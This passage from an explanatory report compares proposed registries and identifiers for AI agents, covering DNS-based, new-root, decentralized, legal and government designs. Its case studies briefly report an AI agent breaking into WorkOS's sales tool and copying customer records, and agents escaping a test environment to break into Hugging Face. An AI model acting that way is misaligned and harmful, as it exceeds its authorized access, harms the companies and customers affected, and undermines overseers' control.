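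Under the Verisign plan, a long list of an agent's capabilities could slow lookups down. A DNS answer should normally fit in a single packet of roughly 1,200 bytes, because a larger one forces the resolver to ask again by a slower method. It may also be hard to get DNS hosting companies to support new record types. ANS and DNSid avoid that problem by putting most of their data in ordinary text records.

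There is also a bid to create .agent as a top-level domain. In April 2026, ICANN began accepting applications for new top-level domains for the first time since 2012, at $227,000 each. The .agent registry would set its own prices and could require stronger proof of identity than .com does, but .agent would still be an entry in ICANN's root zone. ANS and DNSid work under any domain, so nobody would need a .agent name to use them.

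### Designs with a new root

AgentDNS goes furthest in putting work at the top. Liang, Cui and Cheng (2025), in *AgentDNS*, from China Telecom's research institute and the University of Science and Technology Beijing, propose a "root server" that would do far more than the DNS root. They follow an agent that needs help analysing academic papers:

1. A vendor first registers its service with the root server under a name such as agentdns://example/academic/paperagent, along with its address, protocol and capabilities.
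2. The agent that needs help logs in to the root server, which gives it a temporary token that every registered service accepts.
3. The agent describes what it wants in ordinary language. The root server searches its database and returns the best matches, with prices.
4. The agent chooses one and sends its request to a proxy at the root server, which forwards it to the vendor.
5. The root server deducts the cost from the user's prepaid account and pays the vendor.

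A user would need one account instead of one for every vendor, but the AgentDNS operator would control search results, access and payment for the whole system. A DNS root server sees few of the lookups people make and none of the web pages they visit, whereas the AgentDNS operator would see which agents used which services and, unless the parties encrypted their messages separately, what they asked for. An AgentDNS outage would also interrupt requests immediately, while the effects of a DNS root outage would spread over a day or two.

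The Agent Identity Registry System keeps the jobs apart, and its author modelled it openly on ICANN. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, describes three tiers. A governance authority sets policy, as ICANN does. A single registry operator keeps the master database, and competing registrars deal with the agents. The process depends on hardware such as the TPM, a security chip found in most recent PCs:

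1. The agent applies to a registrar, and the chip proves that a recognised manufacturer made it and that it holds a particular key.
2. The registrar sends a fingerprint of the chip to the registry operator, which checks that no other identity has ever used that chip.
3. The operator assigns a permanent random identifier made of 20 consonants, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg.
4. The registrar issues temporary credentials that the agent can show to others.

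A relying party looks up the identifier at the registry to learn which registrar is responsible for it, then gets that registrar's public key and uses it to check the credential. The agent must also sign something with its own key, so a thief who has copied only the credential can't use it.

Drake's reason for having one registry differs from the IAB's. If there were several, the owner of one chip could get a new identity from each. Clashes are not the concern, because separate registries could draw at random from about 3.8 × 10^25 possible identifiers with almost no risk of a duplicate. Drake wants each extra identity to require another physical device, so that nobody can cheaply create a million agents to flood a website or fake a crowd of customers. Separate registries could enforce this only by sharing a list of used chips, which would amount to a single index.

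The argument is sound for agents that run on their owner's hardware, but many agents run in data centres, where the cloud provider can create virtual security chips in software. Drake accepts that registering such an agent is no evidence of physical scarcity, and the same applies to agents with only a software key. The reason for a single registry therefore applies to only some of the agents in it. Even for the rest, small security tokens cost tens of dollars each, which would deter spam more than high-value theft.

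Drake also objects to using domain names as permanent identifiers, because owners rent them. If example.com expires and someone else buys it, the new owner could inherit the reputation of the old owner's agents. Courtney and colleagues try to prevent this by having the registration authority recheck control of the domain at each renewal and revoke the old registration if the owner has changed. DNSid would keep a history that survives a change of owner. Drake instead makes identifiers permanent and gives nobody the power to revoke them.

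This protects agents from a registry that abuses its position, but it also lets a fraudulent agent keep its identifier for good. Relying parties would need a separate reputation service to warn them about it. Drake acknowledges that courts and sanctions could still disrupt the organisations involved. An order against a registrar would affect all its agents at once, and they would have to move to another registrar.

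A different proposal from 2026 would put much less at the top. Its Agent Root would list only the suffixes of trusted registries, and each registry would keep the entries for its own agents. The DNS root zone works similarly for top-level domains. The root would be small and would rarely change, but someone would still have to decide which registries to trust.

### Several registries, or none in charge

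The NANDA project, which Ramesh Raskar leads at the MIT Media Lab, tries to keep its index very small. An entry contains little more than the agent's identifier, a signature and the address of a document called AgentFacts. That document lists what the agent can do and where to reach it, so an agent can change servers without updating its index entry. Outside bodies can sign the claims in the document. Raskar's group calls the system a "quilt" because the index can also lead to agents in registries that companies or governments run. Each of those registries can set its own rules, but a client still needs to know where to find the index.

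AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that Cisco started, distributes the index itself. Its Agent Directory Service works roughly as follows:

1. A developer writes a record of the agent's skills and signs it.
2. The software computes a fingerprint of the record, which becomes its identifier. Anyone can do this without asking a registry.
3. The developer's directory server announces the skills to other servers, each of which holds part of a shared index.
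4. A client searches for a skill, downloads a matching record from whichever server has it, and checks the fingerprint and signature.

The fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the record, but not that the developer told the truth. The client also has to decide whose signatures to accept. AGNTCY now supports ANS identities for this purpose, according to the Linux Foundation, so a directory without a root can carry names that depend on ICANN's root. To join the network, a new directory server needs the address of at least one existing server. DNS resolvers similarly need a list of root servers to start, but a new directory server can use any working member.

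OpenAgenet divides agents into separate trust domains instead of placing them all under one authority. Another proposal, *Agent Name System (ANS)* (Song and Yuan, 2026), would connect readable agent:// names to the cryptographic identities of computers on a separate agent network. It has the same initials as GoDaddy's system. The draft expired in September.

Some agent registries run on blockchains. Under ERC-8004, a specification for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, an owner registers an agent by sending a transaction to a shared program. The program issues a token with the next number in sequence. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and addresses. A client reads the token, fetches the file and can check that the owner holds the matching key.

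Each blockchain can have its own ERC-8004 registry. An agent's full identifier includes the blockchain and the address of the registry program, so agent 22 on one chain can't be mistaken for agent 22 on another. No body has to coordinate the registries. But an owner can register the same agent on several chains, or a thousand fake ones, for the price of the transactions. Owners can also sell their agents' tokens. The sale is public on the ledger, so it is easier to notice than the sale of a company that owns an agent's domain, but the ledger doesn't show who the buyer is unless the buyer reveals it.

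### Who would earn money from them

The companies promoting these designs usually present them as neutral infrastructure. Sine, which sells domain names and certificates, warns that without a shared standard, agents will work best with their own company's preferred merchants, and argues that no single company should control the system. That is a reasonable argument for an open standard, but Sine would benefit from its design, as would the sponsors of most of the other designs.

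| Design | Who could profit | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ANS | Registrars, certificate authorities and DNS companies | GoDaddy runs a live registry, and the specifications are still drafts |
| DNSid | Known, a new company, and domain registries | Draft due to lapse on 31 December |
| Verisign's records | Verisign and other registries, if agents increase demand for domains | Draft from June 2026 |
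| .agent | The winning applicant | Not in the root zone |
| AgentDNS | The root operator, which handles every payment | Draft lapsed in April 2026 |
| Agent Identity Registry System | Registrars that sell memorable names | Beta version that the author runs |
| NANDA | No obvious seller of names | Research project with working prototypes |
| AGNTCY | Cisco and other suppliers of agent software | Open-source software that organisations can run |
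| ERC-8004 | Ethereum's operators and companies that sell blockchain services | Live on Ethereum since January 2026 |

The domain industry's profit is uncertain. A company can create as many names as it likes under a domain it owns, so 500 agents at example.com need not bring Verisign any more revenue. Registries would gain mainly from customers who bought a separate domain for each agent, or who had no domain before. Registrars have more to sell than registries, because they can charge for certificates, hosting and checks on an agent's owner.

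Identity Digital, which says it operates more than 34 million domains, spun DNSid out as a separate company, Known, in September 2026. In July, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cerf, who sat on ICANN's board when it chose the first new domains in 2000, was joining the project. CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* reports four more advisers since then. These well-known supporters may help DNSid gain attention, but their support doesn't show that anybody is using it.

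GoDaddy's registry is open to the public, but the Agent Name Service project's site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the published specifications as drafts under active development. According to CircleID, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found in June that the reference software used mock cryptography for demonstration. The project has since published a runnable registry and log that developers can test on their own machines.

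The Agent Identity Registry System is even less complete. Drake runs the only registrar the draft describes, as well as the trial registry and both services that accept its credentials. The trial registry can create identities and check for duplicates, but it doesn't yet support the other commands in the design. The governance authority meant to supervise everyone doesn't exist yet. Drake says that an interim operator must store copies of all the data with a third party and commit to handing over the registry when the authority chooses a permanent operator. ICANN's history suggests that such interim arrangements can last for many years.

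### The IETF takes on part of the problem

With so many competing drafts, the IETF held a session in Vienna on 21 July 2026 to consider a working group called Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN). According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), participants argued at length about whether an agent should be able to search the entire internet for, say, an agent that can translate French into English, or only search within its own company and among known partners.

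Several experienced engineers thought that internet-wide agent discovery would not work. Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to exclude it because he considered it unsolvable, but he thought discovery was manageable within one organisation, where company directories already do something similar. Eric Rescorla said that discovery at internet scale was "not plausible" and that it was far too early to ask whether to use the DNS. Stephen Farrell doubted that the DNS could handle a request such as finding an MRI scan.

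Finding an agent by capability is difficult partly because a description such as "someone who translates French", unlike a domain name, doesn't indicate which server a resolver should query next. A system would have to search every translator's description, judge which claims were true and rank the results. Toerless Eckert suggested collecting all the descriptions in a large database and letting an AI system answer questions about them. The operator of such a database could greatly influence which agents found work without controlling anyone's identifier.

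Others at the meeting worried about what a narrow group would leave out. Usama Sardar argued that the work had to cover trust, because some of the agents that clients found on the open internet would be malicious. Steven Mih, who builds such systems, pointed out that many agents have no domain name and asked the group not to treat them as second-class citizens. Raskar suggested combining DNS with other methods, because different organisations may manage an agent's identity, its description and the computer it runs on. Ihsanullah, who wrote DNSid, wanted the group to state which identity features it would depend on before designing a protocol.

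The area director responsible for the session, Éric Vyncke, insisted on a narrow scope, and the charter that the IETF approved in October follows that advice. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) gives the group three situations to work on:

- finding agents on a local network, such as all the agents in a shop;
- finding agents within an organisation;
- finding agents that belong to a cooperating party, such as all the agents of example.org.

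In each case the client learns only basic public facts, such as an agent's type, how to reach it and which protocol it uses. The group will consider the ordinary DNS and a version of it for local networks. Its initial charter excludes catalogues of capabilities, indexing and search across the wider internet, methods for evaluating trust, and identity management for agents. A later charter or another working group could cover these.

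A client using DAWN's methods across the internet will therefore need to know where to send its query, and in most cases it will need a domain name to start from. That favours designs that build on the DNS, although the charter doesn't select any of them. The IETF has also left others to decide who vouches for an agent's owner. For now, the companies behind ANS, DNSid and their rivals each decide this for their own users.

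## Which jobs of an AI agent registry need a single root?

An agent registry has five jobs, and whether it needs a single root depends on the job. The break-in at WorkOS is a useful test case because the company has published a detailed account of it.

### What an identifier would have changed at WorkOS

The agent first reached WorkOS's internal sales tool on 25 October, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). Nobody noticed until 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the agent had finished copying records in bulk, including customers' contact details and summaries of sales calls. On 2 November the company announced in *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that the intruder had used an AI-assisted attack framework, but could not name an owner. Between 3 and 5 November the researcher sent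 WorkOS timestamps and details of the requests, which an outside forensics firm matched to its logs.

If every request had carried a valid identifier linked to the researcher, WorkOS could have contacted the researcher on 30 October, four to six days sooner, and its first notice could have told customers who had their data. But WorkOS would not have caught the agent any earlier, because nobody was looking at the requests until the copying was over. The identifier also would not have shown what happened to the data afterwards, so WorkOS would still have only the researcher's word that the copies are gone and that nobody else received them.

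The forensic work would still have been necessary. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that an attacker could make an agent appear to belong to someone else, and that innocent users might then face accusations they lack the expertise to refute. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

The agent probably wouldn't have carried an identifier anyway. The researcher was running it on cybersecurity benchmarks in a closed test environment, where it had no outsiders to identify itself to. The makers of ARTEX, the framework the researcher used, could add an identifier to every request by default. But within three months ARTEX went from a security-testing tool to a standard tool for attackers (Zorz 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*), and attackers would have good reason to remove the identifier.

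WorkOS probably would not have turned away an agent without one either. The tool was open to the internet by mistake and accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines. A proper login would have kept the agent out without any registry.

A single root would have added very little. An identifier such as agent7.example.com already shows where to look for the owner, and so would one that began with the name of a registry. WorkOS would have had to decide whether to believe that registry, but an investigator can follow up a lead even from a registry that is unfamiliar or has a poor reputation. A registry's reputation matters much more to a company that must decide in a fraction of a second whether to let an agent in.

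### What would one entry stand for?

Agents are harder to count than domains. The DNS has never needed a rule for what counts as one domain, because example.com is still one name with one holder even if the holder replaces every server behind it. But an agent's owner can copy it in seconds, split its work among a hundred sub-agents, merge their results and delete the sub-agents.

In an example from *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), someone copies an agent's files to two servers, and both copies contain the same identifier. Under the paper's rules, an agent that restarts or moves to another server is still the same agent, but a copy that somebody else controls independently is a new one. A registry can't tell these cases apart unless the owner reports them.

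An identifier can also change while the agent stays the same. Under FIPA, a set of standards for software agents from the late 1990s, an agent's identifier included its network addresses, so moving the agent gave it a new identifier. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) points out that someone reading old logs could not then tell whether two identifiers belonged to the same agent. The paper finds the same weakness in A2A, a current protocol that identifies an agent by the web address of its description. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) advises against permanently tying an agent's identity to a device, an application or one running copy of a model.

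Chan and colleagues would give an identifier to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The identifier would have one part for the system and one for the instance. It could lead to documentation, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created. They suggest these rules for awkward cases:

| What happens | What the identifier does |
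|---|---|
| A user saves a session and reloads it later | Stays the same |
| A user splits a session into two branches | Each branch gets its own, linked to the original |
| Software combines several instances into one | The combination gets a new one, which can link to its parts |
| A user fine-tunes the system (trains it further) | The system part changes and links to the old one |

At WorkOS, an identifier of this kind could have shown whether the same run of the agent carried out both the first access and the bulk copying five days later. The links between instances would be more useful against organised fraud. In one of the paper's scenarios, a scammer's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has each phone victims. The police could start from any call and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

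The scheme relies on AI companies to record the links, and a user can break a link by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer has no AI company to issue an identifier. Chan and colleagues leave the details of that case to later work.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity lets a court determine which human is responsible for an act, while thick identity lets it determine which agent acted. An agent here is a group of AI processes that behaves as if it has one coherent set of goals.

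They imagine a person who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out many cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

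WorkOS needed thin identity, since it wanted a person to contact. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need thick identity as well, because owners cannot watch everything their agents do, so penalties for owners will prevent only some of the harm. The law would have to give agents their own reasons to behave, for example by taking money they need for their goals. To explain why this requires knowing which agent is which, they describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. But if each twin is equally happy when either succeeds, a court has to punish both to deter either. In the same way, whether 17 copies count as one agent or 17 depends on whether they share goals.

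They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp and discloses the ownership. A public registry records the A-corp's public keys.
2. The owner gives the private key to an AI manager, which issues limited permissions to other agents. One might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
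3. A bank or shop dealing with one of these agents checks its signature and permissions against the registry.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the permission back to the A-corp, and from there to its owner.

The registry provides thin identity, with the state or a body the state designates as the root of trust. Thick identity is supposed to develop without the registry deciding it. An A-corp would hold its own money and computing power, so its managers would have reason to keep out agents with different goals. A-corps that let such agents in would waste their resources and close.

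That last step is a prediction about markets that don't yet exist. The thin part also has a weakness. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's losses to the owner's stake, so a reckless owner could register an A-corp with almost no money in it. They expect courts to hold such owners personally liable, as courts sometimes do with ordinary companies.

The proposal gives the registry great authority but does not require a single global root. It says the states' existing company registries could do the work in the United States, though there is a case for a federal one. Other countries would have their own registries and recognise foreign A-corps that met minimum standards. A global root also couldn't settle thick identity, because its operator would have to know which of millions of short-lived processes shared the same goals.

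### The five jobs in turn

**Keeping identifiers unique** doesn't require a new root, because random numbers, public keys and names under an owner's domain all avoid clashes. People have less reason to compete for particular identifiers than for domain names, since software will read most agents' identifiers. Arbel and colleagues prefer arbitrary strings, like the number on a driving licence, because readable names make mistakes more likely.

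Drake's rule of one identity per security chip is a better reason for a single allocator. But a ticket seller worried about crowds of fake agents could apply the same limit to its own customers, without knowing what identities they use elsewhere. A central allocator can't solve the separate problem of copied agents, because copying an agent doesn't involve asking for a new identifier.

**Resolution** is the job with the strongest case for a single root. Someone who finds an unfamiliar identifier in a log needs to know where to look it up, and if there were ten unconnected systems, they might have to try all ten. The DNS root already provides a common starting point, and an agent whose owner has no domain can use a name under its registry's domain.

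*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a second root, called the Agent Root. Resolvers would download its list of trusted registries and then copy agents' details from each registry into their own indexes, so lookups could continue during an outage at the Agent Root. Resolvers would use the list mainly to determine which registries to trust, so it serves authentication more than resolution.

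How long registries keep their records matters more. WorkOS would have needed to look up the agent within days, but a court might need to do so years after the agent was gone. Chan and colleagues compare keeping agent records to the rules that require financial institutions to keep records for a fixed period. Registries could agree on such a rule without sharing a root.

**Authentication** works with several trust anchors, as it does on the web, because its defences against attack don't depend on having only one issuer. Chan and colleagues list three attacks that an identifier system has to resist: altering an identifier on its way to the relying party, forging a new one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine one to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires a cryptographic link between the identifier and what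 the agent sends.

*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that uses a global registry as its trust anchor. That registry could be one central service, a federation or a shared ledger.

The case for a single root is that several trust anchors give attackers more targets and that few businesses can judge dozens of issuers. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company knows its own agents directly and partners can rely on an agreement, but strangers on the open internet can judge an agent only by its behaviour, which is easy to fake. The paper also says that agents still lack an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit that made web certificates free and automatic. But Let's Encrypt succeeded as one certificate authority among many, so the cheap, widely accepted issuer that agents need doesn't have to be the only one.

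**Attribution** needs several roots under common rules, because the people and companies behind agents have their legal identities in particular countries. The state that registered a company can demand its records and punish false entries, whereas a global registry would usually have to ask that state for help. A single root would, however, give investigators one place to ask and make it harder for a scammer to spread agents across registries that don't share information.

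A global registry of owners would also attract thieves, and governments that want to find their critics. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold an owner's identity and disclose it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Arbel and colleagues compare their own system to a credit card, where the shop checks that the card is valid while the bank knows who holds it. In either arrangement, the intermediaries would need shared rules on how carefully to check owners and when to reveal their identities.

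**Suspension and revocation** are less effective for agents than for websites. When a registry suspends a domain, visitors can no longer look up the site's address. An agent that makes requests doesn't need anyone to look it up, so after revocation it can keep using any service that doesn't check the registry. Stopping it altogether is up to its operator or the owner of the computer it runs on.

The best argument for giving revocation a single root is speed. If an agent starts emptying bank accounts, every bank should hear about it at once, and the agent shouldn't be able to return under an identifier from another registry. InterSAGE would also cancel the credentials of every agent to which the revoked one had delegated authority, which would help against a swarm. But anyone who could revoke agents worldwide could also disable all of a company's agents by mistake or under a court order. *Toward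 a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) favours federated registries because a relying party can ban one organisation's registry without waiting for global agreement. Banks could still subscribe to a shared feed of warnings and decide for themselves which to act on.

### Why would a harmful agent register?

A shop registers a domain because customers could not otherwise find its website, but the operator of a harmful agent would rather not be found, and the agent can usually work without an identifier. Arbel and colleagues add that even careful owners have some reason to avoid identification, since any agent might cause an accident and its owner could be liable.

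The incentive to register therefore has to come from relying parties. If a bank refuses payments from unidentified agents, every honest operator who wants to use that bank has a reason to register somewhere. Good records don't give operators that reason if nobody consults the registry. Chan and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, which became normal without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

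Websites could put similar pressure on agents, but first they have to recognise them. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a service that deals only with agents can demand an identifier from every visitor. A service that also deals with ordinary software can't easily do this, because most programs have no identifier. Tests to tell people from machines are unreliable, so a harmful agent could pretend to be a person or a simple program. The paper suggests that services open a separate channel for agents, with more generous usage limits to attract legitimate ones. Services could then keep the limits on their ordinary channels tight enough to restrict any agents hiding there.

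How strict should relying parties be? Arbel and colleagues want the law to require both registration by agents and checks by the businesses that deal with them. They give four reasons why voluntary checks would fall short:

- The victim of an accident, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never had a chance to choose whom to deal with.
- Some agents will present false credentials.
- Some businesses, such as sellers of illegal goods, prefer their customers to be anonymous.
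- Other businesses will avoid asking questions because checks cost money and lose sales.

A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. Arbel and colleagues also mention a lighter version covering only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They recommend limited experiments, in which services might slow down unidentified agents but not exclude them, and they think the case for identifiers is strongest for large payments and for services that let agents contact people. These uses seem a better place to start than a rule for the whole internet, which would reduce everyone's privacy and still miss the agents that pass as people. Banks already check their customers, so the extra burden on them would be modest, and a mistake in a large payment can be very costly.

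### Can operators just pick the laxest registry?

If there are several registries, a dishonest operator can choose the one with the least strict checks. Registries may even compete to be the most lenient, because they earn their fees from the operators they are supposed to check.

Something similar happened with privacy seals for websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes how TRUSTe certified sites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A dubious site had more to gain from a seal than a site that people already trusted.

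The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has raised a related fear that companies run by algorithms might move to whichever jurisdiction regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can set conditions on access to things these companies can't easily do without, such as American customers or computing power. An operator might then register in a lax country but would gain little.

A single root doesn't by itself keep false information out of a registry. The DNS has one, and buyers can still give registrars false contact details. Keeping it out depends on whether somebody sets a standard, inspects the registries and excludes the bad ones. The body at the root could do this, but so could a federation, or relying parties acting separately. Browser makers excluded the certificate authority DigiNotar within days, without asking ICANN or any government.

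Unlike browser makers, most relying parties will not investigate 50 registries themselves. A dentist whose website takes bookings from patients' agents will use whatever list of registries comes with the booking software, and the software company may have taken that list from a cloud provider or payment network. A few large platforms could therefore decide which registries are worth joining, even if anyone was free to start one.

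Kroehl (2026) addresses this kind of power in *Trust Without Trusting*. Anyone can check a signed credential without a central service, but a marketplace can still decide whom to admit, and it may apply its rules out of public view. A platform that sells its own agents could drop a rival's registry and blame weak identity checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that having to build a reputation often favours established firms over newcomers, and that putting agents' descriptions in a public registry does not make them accurate.

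Kroehl, whose company sells a trust service for agents, proposes that members of a network publish enough evidence for anyone to check whether the network has followed its own admission rules. That could expose a platform that made secret exceptions, but it would not help a registry that a platform excluded under an unfair rule. Participation would also be voluntary, and a dominant platform has the least reason to take part.

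An applicant that ICANN rejects can ask for an independent review. If a payment network dropped a registry, the registry might have only the network's own complaints process and the courts. But other networks could still accept it, whereas a registry expelled from a single root would have no other root to join.

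## Which governments are building their own agent registries?

China has gone furthest, because its state bodies already issue identity codes to agents. The United States has a technical project and two bills. Singapore and the European Union have related rules, but neither has a general registry of agents.

### China's identity codes

On 26 June 2026, China's standards authority announced GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven national documents on how agents should connect. They cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and the use of outside tools. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) reports that the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry, led the drafting with Huawei, Tsinghua University and others.

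The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how registration works:

1. A registration service provider verifies the agent.
2. The provider creates an account for the agent, assigns it an identity code and issues its credentials.
3. Before two agents work together, each authenticates the other, and their credentials help determine what they may access.
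4. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

Each code belongs to one agent, but the ministry does not explain when a copy of an agent counts as a separate agent. The design separates identity from discovery, so the body that issues codes need not also decide which agents appear in search results.

The codes are hierarchical, so if several providers assign them, some body has to give each provider its own part of the namespace, as IANA gives blocks of addresses to the regional registries. The ministry does not say which body would do this.

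China's agent codes might sit under the object identifier (OID) tree, an older numeric namespace that the ITU and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) run together. In the identifier 1.2.156, the 1 stands for ISO, the 2 for its national members and the 156 for China, which can assign everything below that point. The institute that led the drafting of GB/Z 185 also runs China's national OID registration centre, so it could put agent codes there without asking anyone abroad. That makes a link plausible, but the ministry's explanation mentions only a "hierarchical identifier system", not OIDs.

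Even if the codes belong to the OID tree, the international bodies at the top would have little power over them. Those bodies would supply only the number 156 for China, which comes from the same ISO standard that Postel used to avoid deciding what counted as a country. The number would keep Chinese codes from clashing with anyone else's, but a foreign shop would still need to know where to look one up. Engineers have designed an international lookup service for OIDs, and ISO (2025) has published rules for choosing the agency that operates it. The service works through the DNS, so a shop using it to look up a Chinese code would start from ICANN's root.

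Few agents have received codes so far. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that the organisers of a July ceremony in Beijing announced they had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in important industries. One registration authority meeting the ANS draft's target rate could register that many in about two hours.

Nobody has to use the codes yet, because GB/Z documents are only guidance. Zhu Meina, a senior official at the standards authority, said the identity code standards would become mandatory "in due course", according to Securities Times' *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯*. Zhu said starting with guidance lets several technical approaches coexist and leaves room for trial and error. More than 50 companies were running pilots at the time.

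SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) adds that the authority first wants feedback from these pilots. SESEC, which represents Europe's standards bodies in China, warns that every agent operating there may soon need a code that follows Chinese standards. A mandate would give honest operators a reason to register, which voluntary systems don't. It would do less to stop agents like the one that broke into WorkOS, unless Chinese services also refused to deal with agents without a code.

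### Other state systems in China

A mandate would also force China to choose between its own systems, or at least connect them. On 24 April 2026 the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, joined China Telecom and a private partner in releasing a domain name system for agents. GMT8 Press' *Intelligent entity internet domain system and AI intelligent entity gateway system released* (2026) lists the system's aims as network-wide identification, service discovery, consistent authentication and industry governance. The announcement does not specify how the new names relate to the ordinary DNS. If they end in .cn, they depend on ICANN's root, but a separate namespace would need its own root.

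In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another state institute, began a public trial of its own identity network for agents. Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that the network's centres in Beijing, Xiamen and other cities register identifiers, verify identities, resolve addresses and help agents find each other. These services overlap heavily with GB/Z 185.

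China's central government could order everyone to use one registry, but it has not clearly chosen among the several that its institutes are building. In May, three agencies published joint opinions on agents that called for faster work on standards and supported mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes a national registration platform as still "under exploration".

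### The United States

No American agency assigns identifiers to agents. The main technical work is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on agents inside companies. They asked how an access system can tell an agent from a person, how to link the agent's actions to the human who authorised them, and how to issue and revoke its keys. They want to build on existing standards such as OAuth, which gives a program a limited token instead of its user's password.

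Under this approach, each company keeps its own list of agents and is in effect its own root. That is sensible, since the company controls both the agents and the systems they use. But Booth and colleagues exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, at least at first, and those are the agents that a shared registry would help with. The project is also at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the responses, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the page's term for AI.)

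Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) described it as a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents" at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. But under the draft text, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), companies would register, not their individual agents:

1. A company that offers agents to consumers registers with the FTC. The FTC may let it vouch for its own compliance.
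2. Within 180 days the FTC, or an independent certification body that it recognises, evaluates the registration.
3. A user authorises one of the company's agents, which can then use any online platform with more than 50 million American customers on the same terms as the user.
4. The platform can turn the agent away if its provider is unregistered, if the agent repeatedly helps with fraud, or if the user has withdrawn consent.
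5. The FTC can remove a provider whose agents break their duties, for example by acting against a user's interests.

Registering companies instead of agents avoids having to count copies, because a provider with 10,000 agents needs one entry, but the FTC's record alone could not show which agent had acted. The draft gives NIST 180 days to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and its provider's registration, and for passing on revocations in real time. That is very little time, given how many competing designs exist. People who run an agent only for themselves would also count as providers and have to register, which seems excessive for someone whose agent just reorders groceries.

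Warner's draft addresses two weaknesses of voluntary registries. Providers would have a strong reason to register, because registering would give them access to the largest platforms. A platform that shut out a rival's agents on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider could appeal.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Warner cited the attack in support of the bill, but an FTC registry would hardly have prevented it, because none of the about 700 agents involved was asking a shopping site for access on a customer's behalf.

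The break-in also led to a House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. Gottheimer says it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026), but the bill is more modest as described in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). It would give NIST a year to write standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them, keeping tamper-proof logs of what they do and cutting off their access. Organisations would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to comply.

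An inventory of this kind is private, so a hospital could see which agents were on its own network but couldn't look up an outside agent in another organization's inventory. GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell services that could identify agents, support the bill that Lawler and Gottheimer introduced in September. Neither that bill nor Warner's has become law.

### The ITU, Singapore and the EU

At the international level, the ITU launched a focus group in July 2026 on how people and AI agents can identify and trust each other. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026) lists the group's tasks, including common terminology, frameworks for identity and discovery, and a roadmap for possible standards. Debora Comparin, who had distinguished the four things an agent's identifier might stand for, is one of the group's two chairs. The group planned to meet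 first in Paris in November 2026 and then in Geneva in January 2027.

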